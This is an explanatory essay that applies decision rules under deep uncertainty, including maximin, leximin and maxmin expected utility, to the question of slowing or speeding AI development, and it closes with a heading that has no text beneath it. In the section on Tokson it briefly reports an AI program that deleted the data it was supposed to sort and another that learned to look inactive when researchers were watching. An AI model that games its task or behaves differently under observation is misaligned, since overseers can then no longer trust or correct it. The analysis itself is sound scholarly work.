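# Worst-case reasoning about AI delay when both slowing and speeding could end in catastrophe

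## Choosing the pace of AI when the probabilities are disputed

The debate over the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether companies and governments should slow, maintain or speed up the development of the most capable systems. Much of it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Nobody has built such a system, so there are no past launches from which to estimate how often one ends badly. People on both sides therefore argue from the worst that could happen.

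For those who want to slow AI down, the worst case is extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligence with current methods and understanding would be catastrophic. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* makes a weaker claim, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither position needs an exact probability. If AI could kill everyone, and nobody can show that the chance of this is negligible, slowing down looks like ordinary caution.

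Opponents reply that slowing down carries catastrophic risks of its own. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he expects China to gain from it. TVW quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who regards centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. Some sceptics fear that rules written with doomsday in mind would entrench the largest companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom answers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he counts only the interests of people who already exist.

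Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll on the pace of AI development in which 64% of American adults chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

### How far the forecasts diverge

Experts disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe that the two sides have no agreed number to put into an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Among other questions, it asks them for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered this question. Their median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), *Large language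 models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. Well-known individuals disagree even more, with estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranging from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy).

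Some of this spread comes from people estimating the probability of different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a narrower event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert on its panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On that definition, the experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn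 catastrophic by 2030 if business continues as usual.

Yet the 0% to 70% range came from researchers who all answered the same question, so wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. Respondents also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

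The survey numbers are also weak evidence. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the 2024 round replied, and Portfolio relays a warning that the sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies. The answers are also judgments about an event without precedent. In IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, calls a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it.

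Agreement on a probability would not necessarily help either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' answers. He thinks the models probably echo published polls and other human writing in their training data, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and two rules for the worst case

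Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of options, states and outcomes. The options are what the decision-maker can do. A state is a way the world might be, which together with the chosen option fixes the outcome. For example, a traveller who has to reach an airport has two options, the motorway and the back roads. The two possible states are that the motorway is clear and that an accident blocks it. The outcome is the travel time, which is 40 minutes on the motorway when it is clear, 180 minutes when it is blocked, and 70 minutes on the back roads in either state.

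In a decision about the pace of AI, "AI causes a catastrophe" is a poor choice of state because its probability may depend on the pace chosen, as the Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 2% and 10% suggest. "Present safety methods would fail to control a superintelligence" is a better choice because it is true or false today, whatever anyone decides. "A less careful rival is close enough to take the lead" is better for the same reason.

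Risk, in the technical sense, means that the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and has justified probabilities for them. If, according to records, accidents block the motorway on one day in ten, the trip there takes 54 minutes on average, and the traveller should take the motorway, provided that each minute lost matters equally. This reasoning uses the standard method, expected utility, in which the decision-maker multiplies how good each outcome is (its utility) by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

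Deep uncertainty means that the possible outcomes can be listed but no single set of probabilities for them is justified. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the older name "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) separates a pure form, where no probabilities can be given, from a bounded form, where one knows only that a probability lies in some range, such as 10% to 20%. Deep uncertainty includes both forms, but not what he calls ignorance, where even the kinds of harm are unknown. He offers AI as a possible case of uncertainty because he sees no basis for putting the probability that it will produce horrific harm within 50 years at 10% rather than 20%, 40% or 60%.

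One old proposal is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein rejects it as arbitrary, and the AI case shows why. If we divide the future into "extinction" and "survival", extinction gets a probability of one half. If we instead divide it into "extinction", "permanent disempowerment" and "a good future", that probability drops to one third, although we have learned nothing new about AI.

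Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and it requires no probabilities. The motorway's worst outcome is 180 minutes and the back roads' is 70, so a traveller following maximin takes the back roads, even if accidents happen only once in a decade. Sunstein retells an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would see the point of taking the second if they had no idea of the odds. Sunstein adds that the first might become the better choice if the $100 were all but certain. Under maximin the second would still be the right choice, because the rule ignores probabilities even when the decision-maker knows something about them.

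Maxmin expected utility uses whatever partial knowledge there is. The decision-maker first settles on a set of admissible probability distributions, those that the evidence does not rule out. For each option she works out the expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure. She then picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, with *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of option *a* in state *s* and *C* for the admissible set, the two rules are:

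- Maximin: choose *a* to maximize min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*).
- Maxmin expected utility: choose *a* to maximize min over *P* in *C* of Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

Suppose the traveller knows only that the chance of an accident is between 5% and 20%. The motorway then takes between 47 and 68 minutes on average. Even 68 minutes is less than the 70 the back roads take, so maxmin expected utility favours the motorway, whereas maximin favours the back roads. If the chance of an accident could be higher than about 21%, maxmin expected utility also favours the back roads. At 25%, for example, the motorway would take 75 minutes on average.

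The rule's result therefore depends on how wide the set of probability distributions is. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one distribution, and becomes maximin if it contains every possible one. Someone who admits every forecast of AI catastrophe from below 0.01% to 99.9% is close to using maximin, while someone who admits only the range from 5% to 10% is reasoning almost as if the risk were known. Much of the dispute over AI's pace is about which forecasts belong in the set.

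### Ellsberg's urn

Many economists doubt that disputed probabilities call for a special rule. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a case in which people's choices often reveal no such probability.

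An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays $100 if the ball is the right colour.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 | $33 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 | $0 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | $33 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

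Most people choose A over B and D over C. Each choice seems sensible, but no single set of probabilities fits both. Anyone who prefers A to B because it is more likely to win must think red is more probable than black. Anyone who prefers D to C for the same reason must think "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow". Since yellow is in both, they must think black is more probable than red.

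Maxmin expected utility accounts for the pattern. The admissible set contains every mixture of black and yellow that the urn could hold, and the last column gives each bet's lowest expected payoff across that set. By this measure, A beats B and D beats C. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the rule's formal foundations in 1989. Maximin does not rank the four bets, because each of them can pay nothing.

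The urn is evidence about how people choose, and a follower of Savage can say that they choose badly and should revise one of their answers. Sunstein disagrees, arguing that choices may well reveal subjective probabilities, but that this is no reason to think those numbers are sound enough to act on. He gives the example of an urn with 250 blue and green balls in an unknown ratio, where a person's pick gives no information about the actual ratio.

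Forecasts of AI catastrophe are harder to handle than either urn in one respect, because even the upper and lower limits on the probability are matters of opinion. With Ellsberg's urn, anyone can tell from the description that the number of black balls is between zero and 60.

### Five options that the debate runs together

"Slowing down" and "pausing" cover several policies whose worst cases differ, and so does "not slowing down". Five options need separate treatment.

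Continuing at the present pace means developers keep improving and releasing systems along the current trend. That trend already involves rapid change, so it is not a safe baseline. Accelerating means reaching capabilities sooner than that trend implies, for example by adding resources or removing legal obstacles. Trump's stance fits either continuing or accelerating. According to TVW, he has signed orders to limit regulation by the states and, rather than a strict mandate, prefers a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies screen the most capable models before release.

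In a unilateral slowdown, one developer or country slows while the others are free to continue. Anthropic took a limited step of this kind when it withheld its Mythos model, a decision that some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel cited in their forecasts. In a coordinated slowdown, the leading developers or countries slow together under an agreement. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpace human oversight. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

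The last option is to develop a highly capable system quickly, then pause for a limited time before deploying it fully. Bostrom finds this the best course under many of his assumptions and calls it "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Advocates of a worldwide ban may also speak of pausing, but they disagree with him on most of the important questions. The 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast have not said which kind of slowdown they would accept.

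Maximin compares the worst outcome of slowing AI with the worst outcome of speeding it up, so it favours delay only if the worst outcome of delay is milder. There are three arguments that it is not. The first is that when careful developers slow down, less careful rivals may take the lead and cause the catastrophe that the slowdown was meant to prevent. The second is that faster medical progress would have saved some of the people who will die during the delay. The third is that other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, continue during the delay without the help that advanced AI might have given against them.

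## How the list of possible outcomes decides what maximin recommends

Each of the three arguments against delay involves a state in which slowing AI down ends in catastrophe. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so adding one such state can reverse its recommendation. The table below illustrates this with invented figures from 0 (extinction) to 100 (the best future).

| State | Continue at the present pace | Unilateral slowdown | Coordinated slowdown |
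|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI is safe at the present pace | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| B. The present pace ends in extinction, and slower work prevents it | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| C. A careless rival overtakes whoever slows alone | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| D. Another disaster, which advanced AI would have averted, strikes during the delay | 90 | 0 | 0 |

In state A, delay loses 30 points because the benefits of AI arrive later. In B, current safety methods fail, but a slower pace gives researchers time to find better ones. In C, the rival takes the lead from anyone who slows alone and then causes the catastrophe. In D, a disaster such as an engineered pandemic kills everyone while AI is still too weak to help, and coordination doesn't prevent this.

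Suppose four advisers accept every figure in the table but include different states and outcomes in the comparison. The next table gives each option's worst outcome on each adviser's outcome list.

| States on the list | Continue | Unilateral slowdown | Coordinated slowdown | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 60 | 60 | either slowdown |
| A and C | 80 | 0 | 60 | continuing |
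| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 60 | a coordinated slowdown |
| A, B, C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing, since all three tie |

An adviser who considers only A and B has the simplest case for slowing down. If C replaces B, the recommendation reverses, because nothing then threatens those who continue, while a unilateral slowdown can end in extinction. An adviser who takes both B and C seriously ends up close to the position of the AI company employees who called for an international framework, because only a coordinated slowdown avoids extinction in both states. If D is added, a coordinated slowdown loses that advantage.

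Maximin uses only the order of the outcomes, so changing 70 to 65 or 75 would leave every row as it is. It also does not use probabilities, so C counts just as much if the chance of a rival overtaking is one in a million. Maximin would make the same choices if we deleted state A, in which AI is safe, from all four lists or raised its 100 to a million.

Adding a state to the list can lower an option's worst outcome but can never raise it. Longer lists therefore tend to push every option's worst outcome closer to the worst possible. Once each option leads to extinction in at least one state, adding more states cannot break the tie. Sunstein warns of a related problem in regulation, where removing one worst case may create new risks of unknown probability. A defender of maximin can exclude D as unrealistic, but needs a separate test of realism to do so, because maximin does not include one.

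A small change in the outcomes can also break the three-way tie. Suppose a few people would survive the disaster in D, making all three outcomes in that state 10 points better. The gaps between the options in D are unchanged, but maximin now favours a coordinated slowdown, because its worst outcome has risen to 10 while the worst outcomes of the other two options remain at 0. If the few survivors are in B instead, maximin favours continuing, so the choice between the two policies would depend on which of two near-total catastrophes is slightly less complete.

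### Breaking the tie by the second-worst outcome

With all four states on the list, a coordinated slowdown scores the same as a unilateral one in A, B and D and 60 points higher in C, but maximin still ranks the two equally. The usual fix is leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, which compares the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst if those are tied, and so on.

| Option | Outcomes from worst to best | The same, with B split into two states |
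|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0, 80, 90, 100 | 0, 0, 80, 90, 100 |
| Unilateral slowdown | 0, 0, 60, 70 | 0, 0, 60, 60, 70 |
| Coordinated slowdown | 0, 60, 60, 70 | 0, 60, 60, 60, 70 |

In the middle column, leximin correctly ranks the coordinated slowdown above the unilateral one. It also ranks continuing above both, because the second-worst outcome of continuing is 80, compared with 60 for the coordinated slowdown and 0 for the unilateral one.

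Leximin also has the advantage that its recommendation doesn't change when we add a state in which the decision makes no difference. Suppose we take the list with A and B and add a state in which humanity dies out whatever anyone does. Maximin, which recommended slowing down, now gives a tie, while leximin still recommends slowing down. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, made it an axiom that a state in which all options are equivalent should not affect the choice. He showed that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and a handful of other conditions, one of which is that the rule must sometimes reject the option whose best outcome is highest.

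The right-hand column shows the problem. State B covers at least two scenarios. In one, an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. In the other, people misuse AI to cause the catastrophe. An analyst who gives each scenario its own row enters 0, 60 and 60 in both rows. Continuing now then has two zeros and the coordinated slowdown has one, so leximin favours the coordinated slowdown.

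An opponent can respond by splitting D into a pandemic and a nuclear war. Both options then have two zeros, and leximin again recommends continuing, because its third-worst outcome is 80 and the coordinated slowdown's is 60. In this table, leximin recommends a coordinated slowdown if there are more rows of type B than of type D, and continuing otherwise.

This splitting adds no information about how dangerous AI or pandemics are, and every option still leads to the same outcome in the same circumstances. Two people with identical beliefs and values would receive opposite advice because one of them divided the outcomes more finely. The advice would also be easy to manipulate, since either side could get the recommendation it wanted by describing the danger it emphasises in more detail.

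Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, illustrates the problem with a choice between concerts. Alice wants to meet Bob, who will go to either a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. Meeting him is worth 2 to her at Bach and 1 at Stravinsky, and missing him is worth 0. Both choices have a worst outcome of 0, so Alice compares the second-worst outcomes and chooses Bach. Then she remembers that if Bob prefers Stravinsky, she doesn't know which of two football teams he supports. That gives her two Stravinsky states instead of one, and by the same rule she now chooses Stravinsky.

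Nehama's remedy is to break ties by the best outcome, which no amount of splitting can change. With all four states on the list, this favours continuing, whose best outcome is 100, against 70 for either slowdown. This is an odd remedy for a cautious person, because if every policy could end in extinction, the decision would depend entirely on which policy has the best possible outcome. It also leaves the two slowdowns tied, since both range from 0 to 70, although the coordinated one is plainly better.

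### Why no rule escapes the problem

Could some cleverer rule use the outcomes in between without depending on how finely we describe the states? A theorem by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz shows that it could not. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) set out to describe complete ignorance without presupposing a fixed list of states. In the form in which Maskin gives their result, the axioms amount to these:

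- The rule ranks the options, and making a further option available does not change how the existing ones compare.
- Swapping the labels of the states makes no difference.
- If two states have identical outcomes under every option, merging them makes no difference.
- An option that is at least as good as another in every state ranks at least as high.

Any rule that satisfies all four axioms can depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each option. Leximin also uses the outcomes in between, so it must break one of the axioms, and it breaks merging.

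Gustafsson (2022) uses the core of this reasoning to prove a result of his own in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. The version below replaces his numbers with 100 for survival and 0 for extinction.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Z | 100 | 100 | 0 |

States 2 and 3 began as a single state. Before the split, X led to survival in one state and Y in the other. With no reason to favor either state, X and Y ranked equal. If splitting makes no difference, they still rank equal in the table. Y and Z also rank equal, because each leads to survival in two states and extinction in one, and labels don't matter. So X and Z rank equal. Yet Z is as good as X in states 1 and 3 and better in state 2, where people survive under Z but die under X.

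Gustafsson concludes that no rule can be insensitive to splitting, satisfy the other conditions used in this argument, and rank one option above another whenever it is better in one state and no worse in any other. Maximin violates the last requirement, which is why it ties the two slowdowns. Leximin satisfies that requirement but is sensitive to splitting.

In *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa (1957) mention patching maximin by striking out any option that another one beats in this sense before applying the rule. The unilateral slowdown would then drop out. However, the patch makes the comparison between two policies depend on whether a third is available. If X and Y are the only policies available, they tie, but if Z is added, X drops out and Y does not.

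The mathematician John Milnor had already worked out which axioms lead to maximin. His paper *Games Against Nature* (Milnor 1951), written for the RAND Corporation and published in 1954, uses the same conditions on ranking, labels and merging, and requires that an option with a better outcome in every state rank higher. It also adds two conditions. Continuity rules out sudden reversals in the ranking when outcomes change by vanishingly small amounts. Convexity requires that if two options rank equal, tossing a coin to decide between them is at least as good as choosing either. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions.

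Convexity removes the best outcome from consideration. An option that yields 0, 0 and 100 in three states ranks equal to one that yields 0, 100 and 0, since only the state labels differ. A coin toss between them has expected outcomes of 0, 50 and 50, and by convexity it is at least as good as either. Since only the best and worst outcomes count, any option with a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 50 is therefore at least as good as one with a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 100. Repeating the step lowers the 50 to 25, then 12.5, and eventually as close to 0 as we like. By continuity, the best outcome therefore doesn't affect the ranking.

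Luce and Raiffa find convexity persuasive, but they also describe a choice where this kind of caution looks wrong. One option yields either 500 or a loss of 0.01, and the other yields either 100 or 0. Maximin recommends the second, which gives up a possible extra 400 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) later qualified Milnor's theorem by showing that his axioms force the choice of maximin only if the ranges of possible outcomes overlap from state to state. If some states are so bad that every outcome in them is worse than any outcome in the other states, the axioms also allow a rule that ignores those states. A decision-maker could then ignore a hopeless state, but not B or D, where her choice makes the difference between 0 and 60 or between 0 and 90.

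Maximin's ranking can change when the same amount is added to every option's outcome in one state, as happened with the few survivors in D. Milnor also showed that ruling out such changes, together with the conditions on ranking, labels and improvement in every state, leads to the old proposal of treating all states as equally likely. Its results also depend on how states are split, though they change less abruptly. With the four original states, the average outcome is 67.5 for continuing and 47.5 for a coordinated slowdown. With B split into two, continuing leads by only 54 to 50, and with B split into three, the coordinated slowdown leads by about 52 to 45.

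### What defenders of leximin can answer

Gustafsson's theorem gives defenders of leximin their best reply. If every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities depends on how we divide up the states, this dependence is no reason to single out leximin for criticism. But its defenders still need a principled way to draw up the list of possible outcomes.

Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. This test would justify splitting B into misalignment and misuse, since keeping a model from the public would do more against misuse than against misalignment. But a stockpile of vaccines would do more against a pandemic than against a nuclear war, so D splits as well, and continuing again ranks higher. Both B and D would keep splitting, because there is almost always some conceivable policy that works better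 in one version of a disaster than in another. Gustafsson admits that his test would probably make the number of states explode.

Counting only the options actually available would be simpler, but it would break the axiom that a new option should not change how the old ones compare. None of the three options in the table separates misalignment from misuse, so B would remain a single state. If someone then proposed locking models away as a fourth option, B would split, and the coordinated slowdown would move ahead of continuing even if nobody adopted the proposal.

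Defenders can also argue that splitting a state sometimes adds information. Someone who learns that catastrophe can come about in two independent ways may reasonably think it more likely than before. But Luce and Raiffa report the response that anyone who considers one state more likely than another is no longer completely ignorant. They add that real decision-makers usually have some vague partial information. If splitting B matters because it affects how probable we think B is, we need a rule that can use probabilities.

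### From a list of outcomes to a range of probabilities

Maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the admissible probability distributions, can use this partial information. Suppose survival is worth 100 after continuing and 70 after delay, extinction is worth 0, and the highest admissible probability of extinction under delay is 10%. The lowest expected utility of delay is then 0.9 × 70 = 63. If *p* is the highest admissible probability of extinction under continuing, the lowest expected utility of continuing is 100 × (1 − *p*). The rule therefore favors delay only if *p* is greater than 37%.

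More generally, if survival after delay is worth *v* on the same scale and the highest admissible probability of extinction under delay is *q*, delay wins when

*p* > 1 − (*v*/100)(1 − *q*).

The break-even point depends heavily on both inputs.

| Highest admissible probability of extinction under delay | Break-even if survival after delay is worth 50 | If worth 70 | If worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
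| 0% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 55% | 37% | 19% |
| 20% | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| 50% | 75% | 65% | 55% |

This rule handles far-fetched states better than maximin does. Suppose that D is the only state in which a coordinated slowdown ends in extinction, and that its probability is at most one in a thousand. Adding D to the list lowers the worth of that slowdown from 70 to 69.93, whereas under maximin the worth would fall to 0. Splitting a state makes no difference if the limit on its probability still applies to the parts combined. If B has a probability of at most 40%, for example, so do misalignment and misuse together. Splitting can change the result only if the analyst limits each part separately without limiting their sum. Limits of 25% for misalignment and 25% for misuse would then allow B a probability of 50%.

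However, only the upper end of each range matters, because each option's expected utility falls as extinction becomes more likely, so its minimum is always at the most pessimistic forecast. With the same values as before, a range of 1% to 36% for continuing gives a lowest expected utility of 64, and continuing ranks higher than delay by one point. A range of 1% to 38% gives 62, and delay ranks higher. Raising the lower end from 1% to 30% would change neither result, even though it would mean that every optimistic forecast had proved untenable.

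Those most pessimistic forecasts may come from different people. Someone who distrusts present safety methods might give the highest figure for continuing, while someone who fears pandemics gives the highest figure for delay. The rule compares the two figures even if no single forecast contains both.

Maximin therefore favors delay only if delay substantially improves the worst forecast. A frightening forecast about AI is not enough. If survival after delay is worth 70, the lowest admissible chance of survival must be more than 43% higher under delay than under continuing, as when it rises from just under 63% to 90%. Suppose someone applies Yampolskiy's 99.9% to both options because they think a few more years of research would achieve nothing. The lowest expected utility is then 0.1 for continuing and 0.07 for delay, so maximin recommends continuing.

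Expected utility can sometimes settle the choice without a special rule such as maximin. If the lowest admissible probability of extinction under continuing were above 37%, and the risk from delay were still at most 10%, delay would have the higher expected utility on every admissible forecast. Sunstein suggests that regulators use this kind of break-even analysis when the uncertainty has clear bounds. Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary too much for this analysis to settle the choice, since the 37% break-even point lies well inside the 0% to 70% range from the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

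The choice therefore depends on which forecasts are admissible, and the theory behind the rule does not settle this. Three years before the published version of their theorem appeared, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, set out the axioms. The decision-maker must be able to rank all options consistently. An option that is at least as good in every state must rank at least as high, and the ranking must be continuous in roughly Milnor's sense. The two distinctive axioms are these:

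- **Certainty-independence:** if she prefers one option to another, she must still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two options rank equal, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either, which is Milnor's convexity again.

Ellsberg's urn shows the point of uncertainty aversion. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a chance of winning somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to back makes the chance of winning exactly 1/3, whatever the urn contains. Standard expected utility theory gives no value to this kind of hedging, because it requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when each is mixed with any third option, not only with a sure outcome.

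Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. Unless she is indifferent between all options, only one such set fits her preferences. In principle, one could therefore work out her set from her choices, but the theorem doesn't help her decide which set to have.

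Nehama shows that maximin is the only rule that satisfies both Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms and the axioms about labels and merging. Adopting all of these axioms would therefore mean ignoring any partial knowledge of the probabilities.

Without those extra axioms, the decision-maker chooses which forecasts to include in the set. Suppose two governments both use the values 100 and 70 and agree that the probability of catastrophe under delay is at most 10%. One includes no forecast above 25% for continuing, so its lowest expected utility for continuing is 75, and it continues. The other includes forecasts up to 50%, which lowers that minimum to 50, and it delays. Both governments satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

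## Which threats are credible enough to count, and when a missed benefit counts

Neither government has broken a rule, so any reason to prefer one choice over the other must come from outside the axioms. One place to look is the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable only in special circumstances. Sunstein reports the three that Rawls named:

- The decision-maker cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
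- She cares little, if at all, about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options she would reject have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner turned these conditions into a principle for environmental regulation and added a fourth, that the outcomes considered be realistic, so that only credible threats count. His example is insurance, where people pay a premium they will hardly miss to rule out a loss they could not bear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable in itself.

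### AI and the Rawls-Gardiner conditions

Either side of the AI debate can try to meet these conditions.

| Condition | As a reason to slow down | As a reason to continue |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Holds for an AI catastrophe | Holds for a rival's conduct or an engineered pandemic, less so for deaths from known diseases |
| Gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little | Disputed, because slowing postpones the benefits of AI | Fails if extra time might prevent extinction |
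| The rejected option has unacceptable outcomes | Holds if AI could cause extinction | Holds if delay could lead to extinction or mass death |
| The guaranteed minimum is acceptable | Fails if delay could also lead to extinction | Fails if AI could cause extinction |

The realism condition is missing from the table because it decides every "if" in it.

The first condition, that the probabilities are unknown, matters less than it seems. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. The first is that we don't know the probabilities, so we decide as if they were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when we do know the probabilities. Someone who accepts the second reason could remain cautious about AI even if every forecaster agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 5%.

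The second condition is harder to meet. Gardiner thought that climate change met it, because the world economy could afford to stabilize emissions. Sunstein doubts that climate change meets it, since drastic cuts would probably make energy much more expensive and increase poverty. With AI, he expects that eliminating the worst cases would sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred thinks the condition can be met even when the gains are large, provided that the catastrophe is so bad that no gain could outweigh it.

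Whether a missed benefit counts depends largely on who is choosing and how long the delay lasts. A healthy thirty-year-old probably gives up little by waiting five more years for better medicine, but someone with a fatal illness may die before it arrives. A permanent ban would deny both of them the benefits.

Even if we grant the second condition, slowing down must also guarantee an acceptable minimum. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel restates Gardiner's conditions to require that the precaution ensure catastrophe is avoided, which no slowdown of AI can guarantee. AI therefore fits the conditions only if the catastrophes that could follow from delay fail the realism test and those that could follow from continuing pass it.

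Critics also object that the conditions cover only easy cases, which makes them of little use. Sunstein notes that people should obviously pay a dollar if that would remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Steel adds that when all the conditions hold, several rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it, so these cases don't show what to do in harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions even about the standard environmental examples. Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein thinks both applications now look badly out of date, which is a reason not to feel sure that such reasoning suits AI.

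### Tokson's argument for regulating AI

The legal scholar Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, uses maximin to argue for regulating AI now. He was answering the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who held that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson argues that the future path of AI is uncertain and that most experts give at least a 10% chance to extinction or its equivalent. When a new technology creates a non-trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, he thinks policymakers should choose the approach whose worst outcome is least bad. He concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving AI alone or waiting for more evidence.

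Tokson's claim about experts fits the latest AI Impacts survey better than the 2023 round, in which the median answer was below 10%. He also denies that such estimates are baseless. He breaks the catastrophe into three steps and cites precedents for each. For AI that surpasses humans generally, he points to systems that already did so in chess, Go and many standardized tests. For AI that departs from human goals, he cites a program that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it instead, and another that learned to look inactive when researchers were watching. For the extinction of a less capable species, he cites the effect of humans on other animals, whose extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. He says that anyone who estimates the probability of each step can multiply them to get the risk of extinction.

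If each step, given the ones before it, could have a probability anywhere from 30% to 90%, multiplying them could give anything from about 3% to 73%. The precedents are better evidence that the threat is realistic than that it has any particular probability, so they are more useful for Gardiner's condition than for calculating expected utility.

The argument's weak point is that Tokson names no catastrophe that regulation might cause. He concedes that regulation would be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it blocked outweighed the uncertain harms of AI, but weighing benefits against harms in this way means giving up maximin.

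The omission matters little for the kind of law Tokson had in mind. He praised SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. Such requirements need not stop a careful company from keeping its lead, but a pause of several years gives rivals and other dangers much more time. Tokson's argument therefore supports precautions that reduce the danger of AI without creating a comparable danger elsewhere. It is also a good answer to people who think regulators must wait for a precise probability.

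### New dangers and lost miracles

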